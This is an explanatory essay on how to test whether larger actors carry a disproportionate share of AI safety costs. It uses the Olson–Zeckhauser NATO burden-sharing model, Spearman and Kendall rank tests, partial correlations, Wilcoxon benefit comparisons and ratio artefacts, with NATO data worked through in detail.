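# Measuring size and contribution in tests of who carries the burden of AI safety

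## The claim that large actors carry more than their share, and how it is tested

Burden sharing is the division of the costs of a common undertaking among those who benefit from it. Economists have studied it since the 1960s, mainly in military alliances, where a common complaint is that large members pay to protect small ones. AI safety, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing harm, raises a similar question. Companies that train advanced AI models and governments that test them all spend something on safety, and other companies and countries get some of the benefit. These actors differ enormously in size, and the question is whether the larger ones contribute more relative to their size. The usual test comes from a 1966 paper on the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). The calculation is quick, but choosing the figures and interpreting the result are harder.

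### Public goods, and which safety work is one

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they paid for it, and one member's use does not leave less for the others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A satellite network can take on another user at no loss to the rest, but it is not a public good because its operator can shut out anyone who does not pay. Ocean fish are open to every boat, but they are not a public good either, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others.

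Free-riding means contributing less because others' contributions already provide the benefit, and it does not require bad faith. An actor that bears the full burden of its contribution but receives only part of the benefit will stop contributing earlier than the group would like, and earlier still if another actor has already supplied most of what it wanted.

How well this describes AI safety depends on the kind of work. The inputs to safety research are ordinary private goods, because a chip running one laboratory's experiment cannot run another's at the same time, and a researcher has one employer. The knowledge produced spreads more easily. Blomquist and colleagues point to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, where a new technique tends to influence practice across the field even if its inventor restricts it for a while. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by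 Insurance Work?*, adds that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs, which together with these spillovers should make us suspect that companies supply too little of it. That is an inference from the economics of research in general, and nobody has measured the shortfall.

The benefits of testing can spill over in the same way. Once someone publishes a good benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models), any laboratory can run it, and regulators and customers can rely on the scores. For this reason, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats such benchmarks as public goods and predicts that there will be too few of them without public or joint funding. A company's tests of its own model before release protect both its customers and outsiders who never bought anything. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that many potential harms from AI fall on such outsiders, which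 weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. They also note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

The benefit of making one's own product reliable is mostly private. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) draws on older work about product safety to argue that markets reward a company for a safe product if buyers can tell it is safe, but give it much less reason to protect people who don't buy it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that a company can also lose its users' trust through a risky release, which gives it a long-term reason to be careful. But the benefit of a good reputation can be partly public. Trout describes how American nuclear operators discovered after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that they shared one reputation, so a careless operator could benefit from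 the standards of the careful ones.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, puts both kinds of work into one mathematical model. A provider rents out a language model to several competing firms. Safety training by the provider improves the product of every firm, while each firm's own extra training improves only its own. The effective amount of safety data behind firm *i*'s product is

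k<sub>i</sub> + (n + 1)<sup>ρ</sup>

where k<sub>i</sub> is the firm's own data, n is the provider's, and the exponent ρ discounts the provider's data for being less relevant to the firm's task. The same n enters every firm's total, and k<sub>i</sub> enters just one. In this model the provider may invest too little, because its fees do not return the whole gain to it. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the profits of their industry. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice or offensive output, and leaves catastrophes aside.

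"Safety spending" covers different kinds of work. A company with a large budget for stopping its chatbot from making errors may contribute very little to anyone else, and a total that combines this budget with spending on published research won't show that.

### Why the member that wants the good most provides most of it

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked whether national self-interest was enough to explain why the smaller European members of NATO spent lower percentages of their incomes on defence. The pattern was puzzling because the European members were closer to the Soviet Union than the United States was and less able to defend themselves alone. Some people attributed it to American virtue.

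Their argument uses two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same cost of defence but value defence differently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a unit of defence costs 10 and, when Q units are in place, one more is worth 80/Q to Big Atlantis and 40/Q to Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis then always values the next unit twice as highly, and that unit is worth less to both countries as the total grows.

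Acting alone, each country buys units until the next one is worth exactly what it costs. Big Atlantis stops at 8 units and Little Atlantis at 4.

Now they form an alliance, and each benefits from the other's defence as well as its own. If both kept providing as much as before, the total would be 12 units. At that level, another unit is worth about 6.7 to Big Atlantis and 3.3 to Little Atlantis but still costs 10, so both have a reason to cut. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to 8, where a unit is again worth 10 to it. A unit is then worth only 5 to Little Atlantis, so it keeps cutting until it provides nothing. The only stable outcome is 8 units from Big Atlantis and none from Little Atlantis.

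Big Atlantis then pays the entire cost and gets two thirds of the benefit. The alliance also has too little defence. It has 8 units, but the best total for the pair is 12, the point at which the two countries' valuations of another unit add up to its cost of 10.

This all-or-nothing result depends on ignoring what economists call income effects: a country that has already given up a lot for defence becomes less willing to give up more. Olson and Zeckhauser show that allowing for these effects reduces the imbalance without removing it. Suppose the two countries are alike in everything, including income per head, except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and contributes exactly twice as much. That split cannot last. Both countries enjoy the same total defence, and one more unit would cost either of them the same, but Big Atlantis would pay twice as much for it because it has twice as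 many people to protect. Either Big Atlantis will want to add some defence or Little Atlantis will want to cut some, which pushes the ratio of their contributions above two to one.

Economists call the resulting pattern the "exploitation" of the large by the small. The exploitation hypothesis is the prediction that larger members of a group carry a higher burden than smaller ones when they share a public good. "Exploitation" here is only a technical term for a mismatch between what members contribute and what they receive. Olson and Zeckhauser wrote that "no moral conclusions can follow" from a model of this kind, and they thought lecturing the small allies would be pointless because large and small allies were all following their own interests.

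In this argument, the "larger" actor is the one that places a higher absolute value on the good, and national income is only a stand-in for that value. If two allies had equal incomes, the one more worried about the enemy would carry more of the burden. Income is a fairly natural stand-in for how much a country values its defence, since a bigger economy has more to lose. It is much less obvious that a company's revenue tracks how much the company values AI safety.

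The argument also applies only to purely collective benefits. In the 1960s Portugal used its army against an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO's purposes, though the extra troops may have strengthened NATO too. Where contributions bring private benefits like this, small members have their own reasons to keep contributing, and the imbalance shrinks. The imbalance can also disappear in an emergency, when a country does not economise on defence however much its allies supply. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces were growing.

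### The test, step by step

Burden is an actor's contribution divided by its size. For a NATO member this is normally military spending divided by national income. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, keep it apart from a second measure, the ally's share of the whole alliance's spending, which they compare with its benefit share: an estimate of the fraction of the group's total benefit that one member receives. A country that pays half of the alliance's costs should on that standard be getting about half of the benefit. The rank test needs only the first measure:

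1. Divide each actor's contribution by its size to get its burden.
2. Rank the actors by size, with 1 for the largest.
3. Rank them by burden, with 1 for the highest.
4. Calculate how far the two rankings agree.

The last step uses a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders). Using ranks helps when one actor is much larger than the rest. In 1964 the American economy was more than six times the size of the next largest in NATO, so an ordinary correlation would have reflected mostly that one country.

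There are two common versions. Spearman's coefficient works with d, the difference between an actor's two ranks. For n actors without ties the formula, as SPSS Tutorials give it, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n)

(This ρ has nothing to do with the exponent in Tsoy's model.) Kendall's coefficient looks at every possible pair of actors. A pair agrees if the larger actor also has the higher burden, and disagrees if it has the lower one:

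τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here are five invented actors:

| Actor | Size | Contribution | Burden | Rank by size | Rank by burden | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 600 | 36 | 6% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 300 | 12 | 4% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 100 | 2 | 2% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 1.5 | 3% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(125 − 5) = 0.8. Of the ten pairs, A–B and D–E disagree and the other eight agree, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Kendall's τ is often lower than ρ for the same data, but this does not make it weaker evidence. Here it means that in a randomly chosen pair, the chance that the larger actor has the higher burden is 60 percentage points greater than the chance that it has the lower burden.

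If two actors have the same burden, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy. The short Spearman formula is then inexact, and one has to calculate an ordinary correlation on the ranks instead. Such ties occur whenever several small actors contribute nothing.

### What four or five actors can show

A coefficient of 0.8 sounds impressive. With five actors it could easily be luck, and one can find out how easily by counting.

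If size had no bearing on burden, every ordering of the actors by burden would be equally likely. Four actors can be ordered in 24 ways, and only one matches their order by size, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 24, or 4.2%. This is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Three more orderings differ from the perfect match by a single swap of neighbours, and counting them raises the chance to 4 in 24, or 17%. With four actors, then, only a perfect match is significant. With three actors, even a perfect match has a 1 in 6 chance, so the test cannot reach significance.

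Five actors can be ranked in 120 orders. One order matches perfectly and four are a single swap of neighbours away, so the chance of a match at least that close is 5 in 120, again 4.2%. OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* goes through the same count. A single swap gives ρ = 0.9 or τ = 0.8, and any lower coefficient misses the threshold. The ranking of the five invented actors has two swaps. Eight of the 120 orders have a Spearman coefficient at least as high as theirs, a chance of 6.7%, and 14 have a Kendall coefficient at least as high, a chance of 11.7%, so the actors' ranking misses the threshold on both measures.

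These figures are one-sided, meaning they count only orders in which larger actors carry more. That is reasonable here because the exploitation hypothesis specifies the direction in advance. Anyone who would have been equally interested in the opposite pattern has to double the chances. A test with four actors can then never reach significance at the 5% level, and a test with five can reach it only if the ordering is perfect.

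The required coefficient falls as the group grows. It is 0.564 for ten actors and 0.464 for fourteen, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. Exact counts, or tables built from them, are best for small groups because the common approximation is inaccurate below 30 cases, according to SPSS Tutorials. However, Ramsey (1989), in *Critical Values for Spearman’s Rank Order Correlation*, reported that introductory textbooks had printed inaccurate tables.

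A real tendency for larger actors to carry more could well produce two swaps among five actors, and the test is too strict to detect it in that case. An insignificant result in a group this small is therefore very weak evidence that there is no pattern.

### The 1964 result

Olson and Zeckhauser ran the test on 14 NATO members, using gross national product (GNP, the total income of a country's residents) as size and the defence budget as contribution. They measured each member's burden as its defence budget divided by its GNP. The United States ranked first on both GNP ($569 billion) and burden (9.0%), and Luxembourg ranked last on both ($0.53 billion and 1.7%). Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings was 0.490, just above the 0.464 needed for statistical significance with 14 cases. Kendall's coefficient was 0.384, because the larger ally had the higher burden in 63 of the 91 pairs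 and the lower burden in 28. Separate data for 1960 gave a Spearman coefficient of 0.635.

They also checked whether income per head explained the pattern, since the big allies were often the richer ones. It did not, as Kendall's coefficient was 0.445 with income per head held constant, slightly higher than before.

The 1964 coefficient is in the direction the theory predicts, but whether it is significant depends on a single member. In the published table, Portugal ranked 13th in size and 2nd in burden, at 7.7% of GNP, and it accounts for more than half of the sum of squared rank differences (121 out of 232). Leaving Portugal out, which could be defended given the war in Angola, raises the coefficient to 0.73. Leaving out the United States instead lowers it to 0.36, well below the 0.484 needed for significance with 13 cases. According to Sandler and Shimizu, later studies mostly found no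 significant correlation after 1966.

The original paper is more convincing than its headline number alone because it also covers a case where the theory led Olson and Zeckhauser to expect a different result. NATO paid for shared facilities such as pipelines and supply depots through negotiated percentages, so each ally paid a fixed part of every additional unit. An ally that wanted another pipeline did not have to buy it alone, which gave small members much less reason to hold back. The facilities also stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries. For these costs, the correlation between national income and burden was −0.538, meaning that smaller economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on the facilities, even though they spent a smaller share on their armies.

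### Reading the coefficient

A positive coefficient means that larger actors tend to carry higher burdens, as the exploitation hypothesis predicts. It can also arise because large actors get more private benefit from what they spend, as a company with many customers may when it makes its product more reliable, or because they care more about safety. Measuring burden as contribution divided by size can also distort the coefficient, because size then enters both rankings.

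A coefficient near zero means that burden neither rises nor falls steadily with size. Roughly proportional contributions would produce this result, but so would a group in which the middle-sized actors carry the most. The result also doesn't rule out free-riding, since every member could be holding back to a similar degree, leaving the group's total contribution too low.

A negative coefficient means that smaller actors tend to carry higher burdens. This counts against the exploitation hypothesis for that contribution. As the pipelines show, it doesn't necessarily count against the theory behind the hypothesis, because small actors may be sharing costs by agreement or getting something for themselves.

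None of these results proves free-riding, which means that an actor gives less *because* others give. A ranking for a single year cannot show that cause. Better evidence would be an actor that cuts its contribution when others raise theirs. Sandler and Shimizu describe studies that look for this in NATO by relating each ally's military spending to its own income and to what the other allies spent earlier. A negative response to the others' spending would be a sign of free-riding. This method needs figures for many years, while the rank test needs only one.

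## NATO: one alliance, several measures, different results

The correlation that Olson and Zeckhauser found for 1964 disappeared within a few years. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) lists six early studies, all of which found larger allies carrying higher burdens at some point before 1967. In one of them, the link was weakening from 1961. By the end of the decade it was no longer significant, except for 1973 in one study. Sandler and Murdoch's own coefficients fall from 0.31 in 1988 to 0.05 in 1996 and are never significant. Sandler and Shimizu also found no significant correlation for 1999 to 2010, at least in the simple version of the test.

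The pattern seemed to return when Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, reported clear evidence that small allies were exploiting large ones in 2011–2017. Zoroğlu (2025), in *Three Essays on Institutional Design and the Provision of Public Goods*, reran the test for every year from 1993 to 2022 and got a weaker result. The coefficient lay between 0.32 and 0.39 from 2011 to 2015, then fell to 0.17 in 2017 and −0.09 in 2022. On a two-sided test, it was significant at the 10% level in four of Kim and Sandler's seven years, and at the 5% level in only one, 2012. On a one-sided test, the p-values for all five years from 2011 to 2015 are about 5% or less. The data therefore support a tendency for larger allies to carry more in the first half of the 2010s, but they don't show it lasting until 2017 unless one adjusts for other differences between the allies.

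Future coefficients may be harder to interpret because the allies share a spending target. In 2014 they agreed to aim for defence spending of 2% of GDP, and according to HCSS's *Defence burden sharing in Europe*, in 2025 they raised the goal to 3.5% by 2035. If every ally spent close to the target, the ranking would depend on tiny differences, and if they all spent exactly the target, their burdens would tie and there would be no rank correlation to calculate.

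### Why private benefits reduce free-riding

Economists used the joint-product model to explain why the correlation disappeared. In this model, one defence budget buys several things at once. Nuclear deterrence protects every ally, as long as the threat to retaliate is believable. Troops on a border protect the country behind them more than they protect distant allies, and they protect each stretch of the border less if they have to cover a longer line. Some forces help only the country that pays for them. Sandler and Murdoch give the example of British troops in the Falklands.

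A small ally can rely on American missiles, but it can't expect someone else to garrison its islands. Big and Little Atlantis show how much difference this can make. Little Atlantis bought no defence because its ally's 8 units left another one, which cost 10, worth only 5 to it. Now suppose Little Atlantis can also use its own units to patrol its coast, which makes the next one worth an extra 10/q when it owns q of them. It then buys until

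5 + 10/q = 10

which happens at 2 units. Big Atlantis still wants a total of 8, so it cuts its own purchases to 6. Little Atlantis now provides a quarter of the alliance's defence instead of nothing.

The model can also explain the timing. NATO's early strategy was to answer any Soviet attack with a devastating nuclear strike, which made defence close to a pure public good. In 1967 it switched to "flexible response", under which it would answer an attack in proportion and escalate only if necessary. Conventional armies now mattered much more, and an ally that neglected its own could become a weak point and attract an attack. In a study that Sandler and Shimizu cite, allies' responses to each other's spending became more positive after the new strategy took hold, as one would expect if their forces had begun to complement each other.

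I find the joint-product account plausible, but it is not tightly constrained. The correlation began to weaken six years before the change in strategy, and these studies infer the private share of the benefits from strategy and weapons rather than measuring it. Kim and Sandler list Russian nationalism among the developments likely to make NATO's defence more of a public good, yet a Russian threat to particular borders should also give the countries behind them private reasons to spend. The model could therefore accommodate either a rise or a fall in the correlation.

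### The alliance from 1999 to 2010

Sandler and Shimizu wanted to check a 2011 complaint by Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, that NATO had split into members that bore the costs and risks and members that merely enjoyed the protection. They ran the rank test for each year, leaving out Iceland, which has almost no defence spending. The number of allies in the test rose from 18 to 25 in 2004 and to 27 in 2009 as NATO expanded.

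They also calculated two adjusted coefficients, which hold other characteristics of the allies constant:

| Year | Simple coefficient | Income per head constant | Income per head and exposed borders constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 2003 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 2004 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 2007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 2009 | −0.02 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| 2010 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

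In 2000 Sandler and Murdoch calculated how the correlation would change if NATO admitted more countries and the newcomers kept their existing burdens. It rose as they added former communist countries, and they expected the Baltic states in particular to make burden sharing more uneven. When those states and four others joined in 2004, however, the simple coefficient fell slightly. Sandler and Shimizu attribute the fall to many of the poorer entrants devoting a larger share of GDP to defence to fit into NATO's military structure.

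In 2010 many of these countries cut their defence budgets. The simple coefficient rose from −0.02 in 2009 to 0.27, which was still not significant, but Sandler and Shimizu thought it might be the beginning of a change. Much of the rise seems to come from the figures for 2009. They used World Bank data from 2011, in which Latvia spent 2.63% of its GDP on defence in 2009. In the 2024 World Bank data that Zoroğlu used, Latvia spent only 1.42%, and the figures for Estonia and Bulgaria are lower too. With the newer data the coefficient barely changes, from 0.23 in 2009 to 0.28 in 2010. If revisions to data on NATO budgets can move the 2009 coefficient by 0.25, less official figures deserve even more caution.

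### Partial rank correlation

The results for 2004 are the most striking in the table. The simple coefficient of 0.14 has a p-value of 0.50, meaning that a coefficient at least this far from zero would turn up half the time if size and burden were unrelated. With income per head held constant, the coefficient is 0.39 and the p-value is 0.05. Adding exposed borders brings them back to 0.15 and 0.29. (An exposed border is a coastline or a land border with a country outside NATO.)

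The adjusted coefficients are partial rank correlations. To hold income per head constant, one ranks the allies by burden, size and income per head. One then fits a line that predicts each ally's burden rank from its income rank, and keeps the errors: how much higher or lower the ally ranks than its income would suggest. The same procedure for size gives a second set of errors, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets. With one control there is a shortcut:

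ρ<sub>12·3</sub> = (ρ<sub>12</sub> − ρ<sub>13</sub>ρ<sub>23</sub>) / √[(1 − ρ<sub>13</sub>²)(1 − ρ<sub>23</sub>²)]

where 1 is burden, 2 is size and 3 is the control.

To see how 0.14 can turn into 0.39, suppose, using made-up values, that the correlation between size and income per head is 0.5 and the correlation between burden and income per head is −0.35. The formula then gives (0.14 + 0.175) / √(0.878 × 0.75) = 0.39. Larger allies tended to be richer per head, richer allies tended to spend a smaller share of their income on defence, and together these tendencies hid a positive link between size and burden.

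The data for 2004 show roughly this pattern. Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands all spent less than 1.6% of GDP, while Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey spent 2% or more. Sandler and Shimizu had included income per head expecting the opposite, that richer countries would spend more because they have more to lose.

Allies with long, exposed borders need more defence and often have large economies too, so geography may explain some of the apparent effect of size.

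Whether to hold borders constant depends on the question. Testing whether a bigger economy carries more than a smaller one with the same income per head and the same exposure requires controlling for both income per head and borders. With both controls, there is little sign that bigger economies carried more in 2004. But in the original theory, size stood for how much a country values the common defence. A country may value it more because it has a long coast to protect, and in that case holding borders constant removes part of what the theory is about. I don't think the statistics can settle whether to control for borders.

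The choice of controls matters just as much for the following decade. In Zoroğlu's data, the coefficient is significant at the 10% level in every year from 2011 to 2017 when income per head is held constant, but it loses significance in all of those years once borders are added as a control.

### Adding peacekeeping and foreign aid

Sandler and Shimizu also tested a broader measure of contribution than military spending alone. Their "security burden" adds payments for UN peacekeeping and foreign aid to the defence budget and divides the total by GDP. They argue that peacekeeping quells unrest that might affect NATO's interests, and that aid makes poor countries more stable. Sandler and Murdoch had run an earlier version of this test for 1994–1997 and found no sign of exploitation.

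With the broader measure, the simple coefficient for 2010 was 0.54, twice the figure for defence alone, with a p-value below 0.01. Canada, Denmark, Germany and Norway ranked higher on this measure because they give a lot of aid, while most of the newer and poorer members had cut back.

Sandler and Shimizu say the evidence begins in 2004, but I disagree. The simple coefficient for that year was 0.31, with a p-value of 0.14. With both controls the coefficient fell to 0.25, yet they report a p-value of 0.07, which is significant at the 10% level. A smaller coefficient for the same 25 allies, with more controls, should be less significant, and the usual formula gives a p-value of about 0.25. Their other p-values with both controls also look too low. For example, they report 0.11 for a coefficient of 0.22 among 27 allies, while Zoroğlu reports 0.30 for the same coefficient and number of allies.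 After this correction, 2010 remains significant in all three versions of the test. There is weak evidence for 2005 and 2008 in the simple version, and almost none for 2004.

Widening the measure doesn't always make large allies look more generous. For 2004, it raised the simple coefficient from 0.14 to 0.31 but lowered the coefficient with income per head held constant from 0.39 to 0.31. This makes sense if aid depends mainly on how rich a country's people are.

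How much of a state's foreign aid counts as a contribution to the alliance is also debatable. Bogers, Beeres and Bollen (2019), in *Burden-sharing for global cooperation on safety and security*, note that in the 1950s and 1960s Western European states used much of their aid to protect economic interests in their colonies and former colonies. They prefer not to add contributions together. They compared 28 NATO states on defence spending, foreign aid, compliance with rules against terrorist financing, cuts in carbon dioxide emissions, and the share of asylum applications accepted, and calculated rank correlations between each pair of measures. The correlations showed no systematic pattern, and their signs changed from year to year. In 2015, Estonia spent over 2% of its GDP on defence and 0.15% of its national income on aid, while Luxembourg spent 0.43% and 0.95%.

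Some of their measures are cruder than others. For instance, they count emission cuts in tonnes without dividing by the size of the country. But if different contributions are close to unrelated, an actor's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the others, and any total depends heavily on the weights. Adding up money is also a choice of weights, and it lets defence dominate because most allies spend far more on it than on anything else in the sum.

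There is no obvious limit to what could count as a contribution. *Pulling Their Weight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting aid to Ukraine in 2022 and the cost of giving up Russian oil, coal and gas. Including the aid seems reasonable to me, but the energy costs are more awkward, because a country that had made itself dependent on Russian gas would get more credit than one that had avoided it.

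### RAND's index

Defence spending measures what an ally puts in, but some budgets produce more usable forces than others. In *Burdensharing and Its Discontents*, Mallory, Germanovich and colleagues (2024) built an index for the US defence department that combines inputs, such as spending on equipment, with outputs, such as airlift and forces deployed abroad. They estimate that the United States bears about 47% of the total burden of collective defence. They call this share disproportionate, but less so than some critics have claimed.

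In Sandler and Shimizu's table, the American share of NATO's military spending in 2010 is 68.41%. The better measure may not explain the whole gap between this figure and RAND's, because RAND's total includes Asian allies and covers a later period. But the type of contribution clearly affects the result. According to Mallory and colleagues, the allies together supply more of the personnel and ground forces than the United States does, while the United States supplies more of the air and naval forces and the intelligence assets. The American share would therefore be smaller in an index that gave more weight to soldiers and larger in one that gave more weight to aircraft carriers.

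The size measure can also change the result. HCSS reports that the United States spent $2,244 per inhabitant on defence in 2024, more than any other ally, while the European members averaged $593. The United States does not always rank first as a share of GDP. In Zoroğlu's figures for 2022, it spent 3.31% and Greece spent 4.00%.

### Comparing spending with benefits

The other approach compares each ally's share of NATO's military spending with its share of the alliance's benefits. Researchers can't observe the benefits directly, so they estimate them from what the alliance protects, usually by averaging an ally's shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders. Sandler and Shimizu added a fourth component, the ally's share of international terrorist attacks. They counted attacks by location in one version and by the victims' nationality in another.

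They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the two sets of shares match. The test subtracts each ally's benefit share from its spending share, drops any zeros, and ranks the remaining differences by absolute size, with 1 for the smallest. It then adds up the ranks of the allies whose spending share exceeds their benefit share, and separately the ranks of those whose spending share is lower. If neither group dominates, the two sums should be similar. The test statistic R is the smaller sum, so a low R is evidence of a mismatch.

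In 2010, with terrorist attacks counted by location, only two of the 27 allies, the United States and the United Kingdom, paid more than their benefit share. The American difference was the largest and had rank 27, and the British difference was 0.36 percentage points and had rank 13. R, the sum of these two ranks, was 40, so the mismatch was significant, as it is whenever R is 107 or lower. With the older three-part benefit share, Sandler and Shimizu found no significant mismatch up to 2002 and a significant one in every year from 2003.

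The American share of spending grew from 55.50% in 1999 to 68.41% in 2010, while its estimated benefit share stayed roughly between 21% and 32%. However, some of this money pays for American interests outside NATO, so Sandler and Shimizu advise discounting the apparent overpayment somewhat.

The test works less well for small groups. With five actors, even the most lopsided result has a 2 in 32 probability (6.3%) of arising by chance, so a two-sided test at the 5% level can never detect a mismatch.

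### Canada's coastline

The benefit estimates can be very strange. In Sandler and Shimizu's figures for 2010, Canada accounts for 2.01% of NATO's spending and receives 16.97% of its benefits, which would make it one of the worst free-riders in the alliance. Canada's land border with the United States doesn't count as exposed, so its exposed border is all coastline, much of it in the Arctic. Zoroğlu's figures imply that this coastline makes up about 59% of NATO's exposed borders. Exposed borders are one of four equally weighted components of the benefit estimate, so the coastline alone contributes nearly 15 of Canada's 17 percentage points.

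I doubt Canada gets anything like this much from the alliance. A long Arctic coast with few people on it is not obviously worth more to defend than the Ruhr. Zoroğlu also tried replacing exposed borders with other indicators of threat. On a three-part average, Canada's benefit share for 2010 is 22.59% with exposed borders, 3.62% with a score for closeness to Russia, and 2.86% with land borders with Russia. Canada's spending share in these data is 1.85%, so it pays less than its estimated benefit on all three measures, but the gap ranges from about 1 to about 21 percentage points.

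The terrorism component causes a different problem, because attacks vary so much from year to year. Greece's benefit share rose from 5.44% in 2009 to 13.11% in 2010, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. NATO's value to Greece is unlikely to have more than doubled in a year.

Sandler and Shimizu give two reasons for using equal weights. Nobody knows how much each ally cares about protecting its economy compared with its population or its borders, so any other weights would be arbitrary too, and most earlier studies used equal weights, which makes the results comparable. These are decent reasons to start with equal weights, but they don't show that other weights would give the same result. When Sandler and Shimizu tested the components one at a time, population shares failed to match spending in every year and GDP shares failed from 2003, but border shares matched throughout. They acknowledge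 that their conclusion holds only if borders and terrorism don't get too much weight.

Borders are also the component on which Canada has 59% of the benefit and pays 2% of the cost. The Wilcoxon test can still give a match because Canada's difference, however large, counts as one rank among 27, and many other allies have differences in the opposite direction. A match here means that overpayers and underpayers roughly balance, not that each ally pays for what it gets.

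### The European members on their own

Zoroğlu's study is the newest of these and focuses mainly on how the European members share the burden among themselves. Without the United States and Canada, the simple rank correlation is significant only in 2012, at the 10% level. Britain, France and Germany's combined share of European spending fell from 65.59% in 1993 to 54.14% in 2022, partly because new members joined.

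For benefits, Zoroğlu combined GDP and population with four alternative measures of threat, again with equal weights, and tested for a mismatch at the 10% level:

| Threat measure | Years with a significant mismatch, 1993–2022 |
|---|---|
| Exposed borders | 2005, 2014–2017, 2019 |
| Land borders with Russia | none |
| Closeness to Russia, in three categories | 2004–2007, 2009–2022 |
| Average of all three | 2005, 2013–2021 |

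For NATO as a whole, all four versions show a clear mismatch in every year from 2004. Among the European members, whether there is a mismatch depends on the version. Zoroğlu recommends using land borders with Russia because they match actual spending most closely.

I don't think this is a good reason. If we pick the benefit measure that best fits the burdens, we can't then use the fit as evidence that allies pay in line with their benefits. The measure also gives implausible results for individual countries. It treats Romania as no more threatened than Spain because neither borders Russia. It gives Estonia 8.34% of the benefits in 2022, when it provided 0.25% of the spending, yet the test finds no significant mismatch for that year.

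## Why dividing by size can create, hide or reverse the pattern

The rank test uses each actor's size twice, to rank the actors and as the divisor in their burdens. If a size figure is too high, the actor may move up the size ranking and down the burden ranking, although its contribution hasn't changed. The coefficient is therefore harder to interpret than a correlation between two things measured separately. A coefficient of zero doesn't mean that contributions are unrelated to size, and a negative one can come from a fixed cost or a bad estimate of an actor's revenue.

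### How fast contributions have to grow

Suppose that contributions grow as a power of size:

contribution = a × size<sup>b</sup>

Dividing both sides by size gives

burden = a × size<sup>b − 1</sup>

The exponent b is an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the contribution rises when size rises by 1%. Burden rises with size only when b is greater than 1. If b is 0.8, an actor ten times as large as another contributes 6.3 times as much, and its burden is 37% lower. The rank test therefore measures whether contributions grow faster than size, not whether larger actors contribute more in total, which they usually do.

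The same arithmetic applies to metabolism. *Some misconceptions about the spurious correlation problem in the ecological literature* (Prairie and Bird, 1989) gives the example of an animal's oxygen use, which rises as the 0.75 power of its body mass. Oxygen use per kilogram therefore changes as the −0.25 power, so larger animals use more oxygen in total but less per kilogram.

Contributions needn't follow a power of size. *Ratios* (2007), a short guide to the statistics of dividing one quantity by another, warns about cases where the numerator has a fixed part. Suppose actors don't react to each other's contributions, and each pays 2 for a minimum safety team plus 3% of its size. An actor of size 100 contributes 5 and one of size 1,000 contributes 32, so their burdens are 5% and 3.2%. The rank correlation between size and burden is −1, although everyone follows the same rule. If each actor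 instead pays nothing on its first 50 units of size and 3% on the rest, the two burdens are 1.5% and 2.85%, and the correlation is +1.

### When contributions have nothing to do with size

Take the extreme case in which size tells us nothing about how much an actor contributes. Logarithms make this easy to analyse because they turn division into subtraction:

log burden = log contribution − log size

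Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of log size and c the spread of log contribution. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities, which measures how far they move together, divided by the product of their spreads. Log contribution has no covariance with log size here, so the only covariance comes from the subtracted term, and it is −s². The spread of log burden is √(s² + c²), because the variances of unrelated quantities add up even when we subtract one from the other. The correlation between log burden and log size is then

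−s² / (s × √(s² + c²)) = −s / √(s² + c²)

With equal spreads this is −1/√2, or about −0.71. It is −0.89 if sizes are spread twice as widely as contributions, and −0.45 if they are spread half as widely.

These are Pearson correlations of logarithms, but Spearman rank correlations would be similar. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) mentions a known relation between the two coefficients for normally distributed data, which converts −0.71 to a Spearman coefficient of −0.69. In samples of only five actors, the average Spearman coefficient would be about −0.6.

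The statistician Karl Pearson described a similar artefact in 1897, using measurements of bones. If three unrelated measurements have the same relative spread, dividing two of them by the third produces ratios with a correlation of about 0.5, even if someone grouped the bones at random. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the derivation. Pearson's correlation is positive because both ratios have the same denominator. In the burden test, one variable is divided by size and the other is size itself, so the artefact is negative.

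The artefact therefore can't explain the positive coefficient that Olson and Zeckhauser found for 1964. In their data, the spreads were 1.78 for log GNP and 2.09 for log defence budget. If budgets had been unrelated to GNP, the formula would give a correlation of −0.65 between log burden and log GNP, but the actual correlation was +0.68. Negative coefficients need more care because the artefact could produce them.

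### Whether such a correlation is spurious

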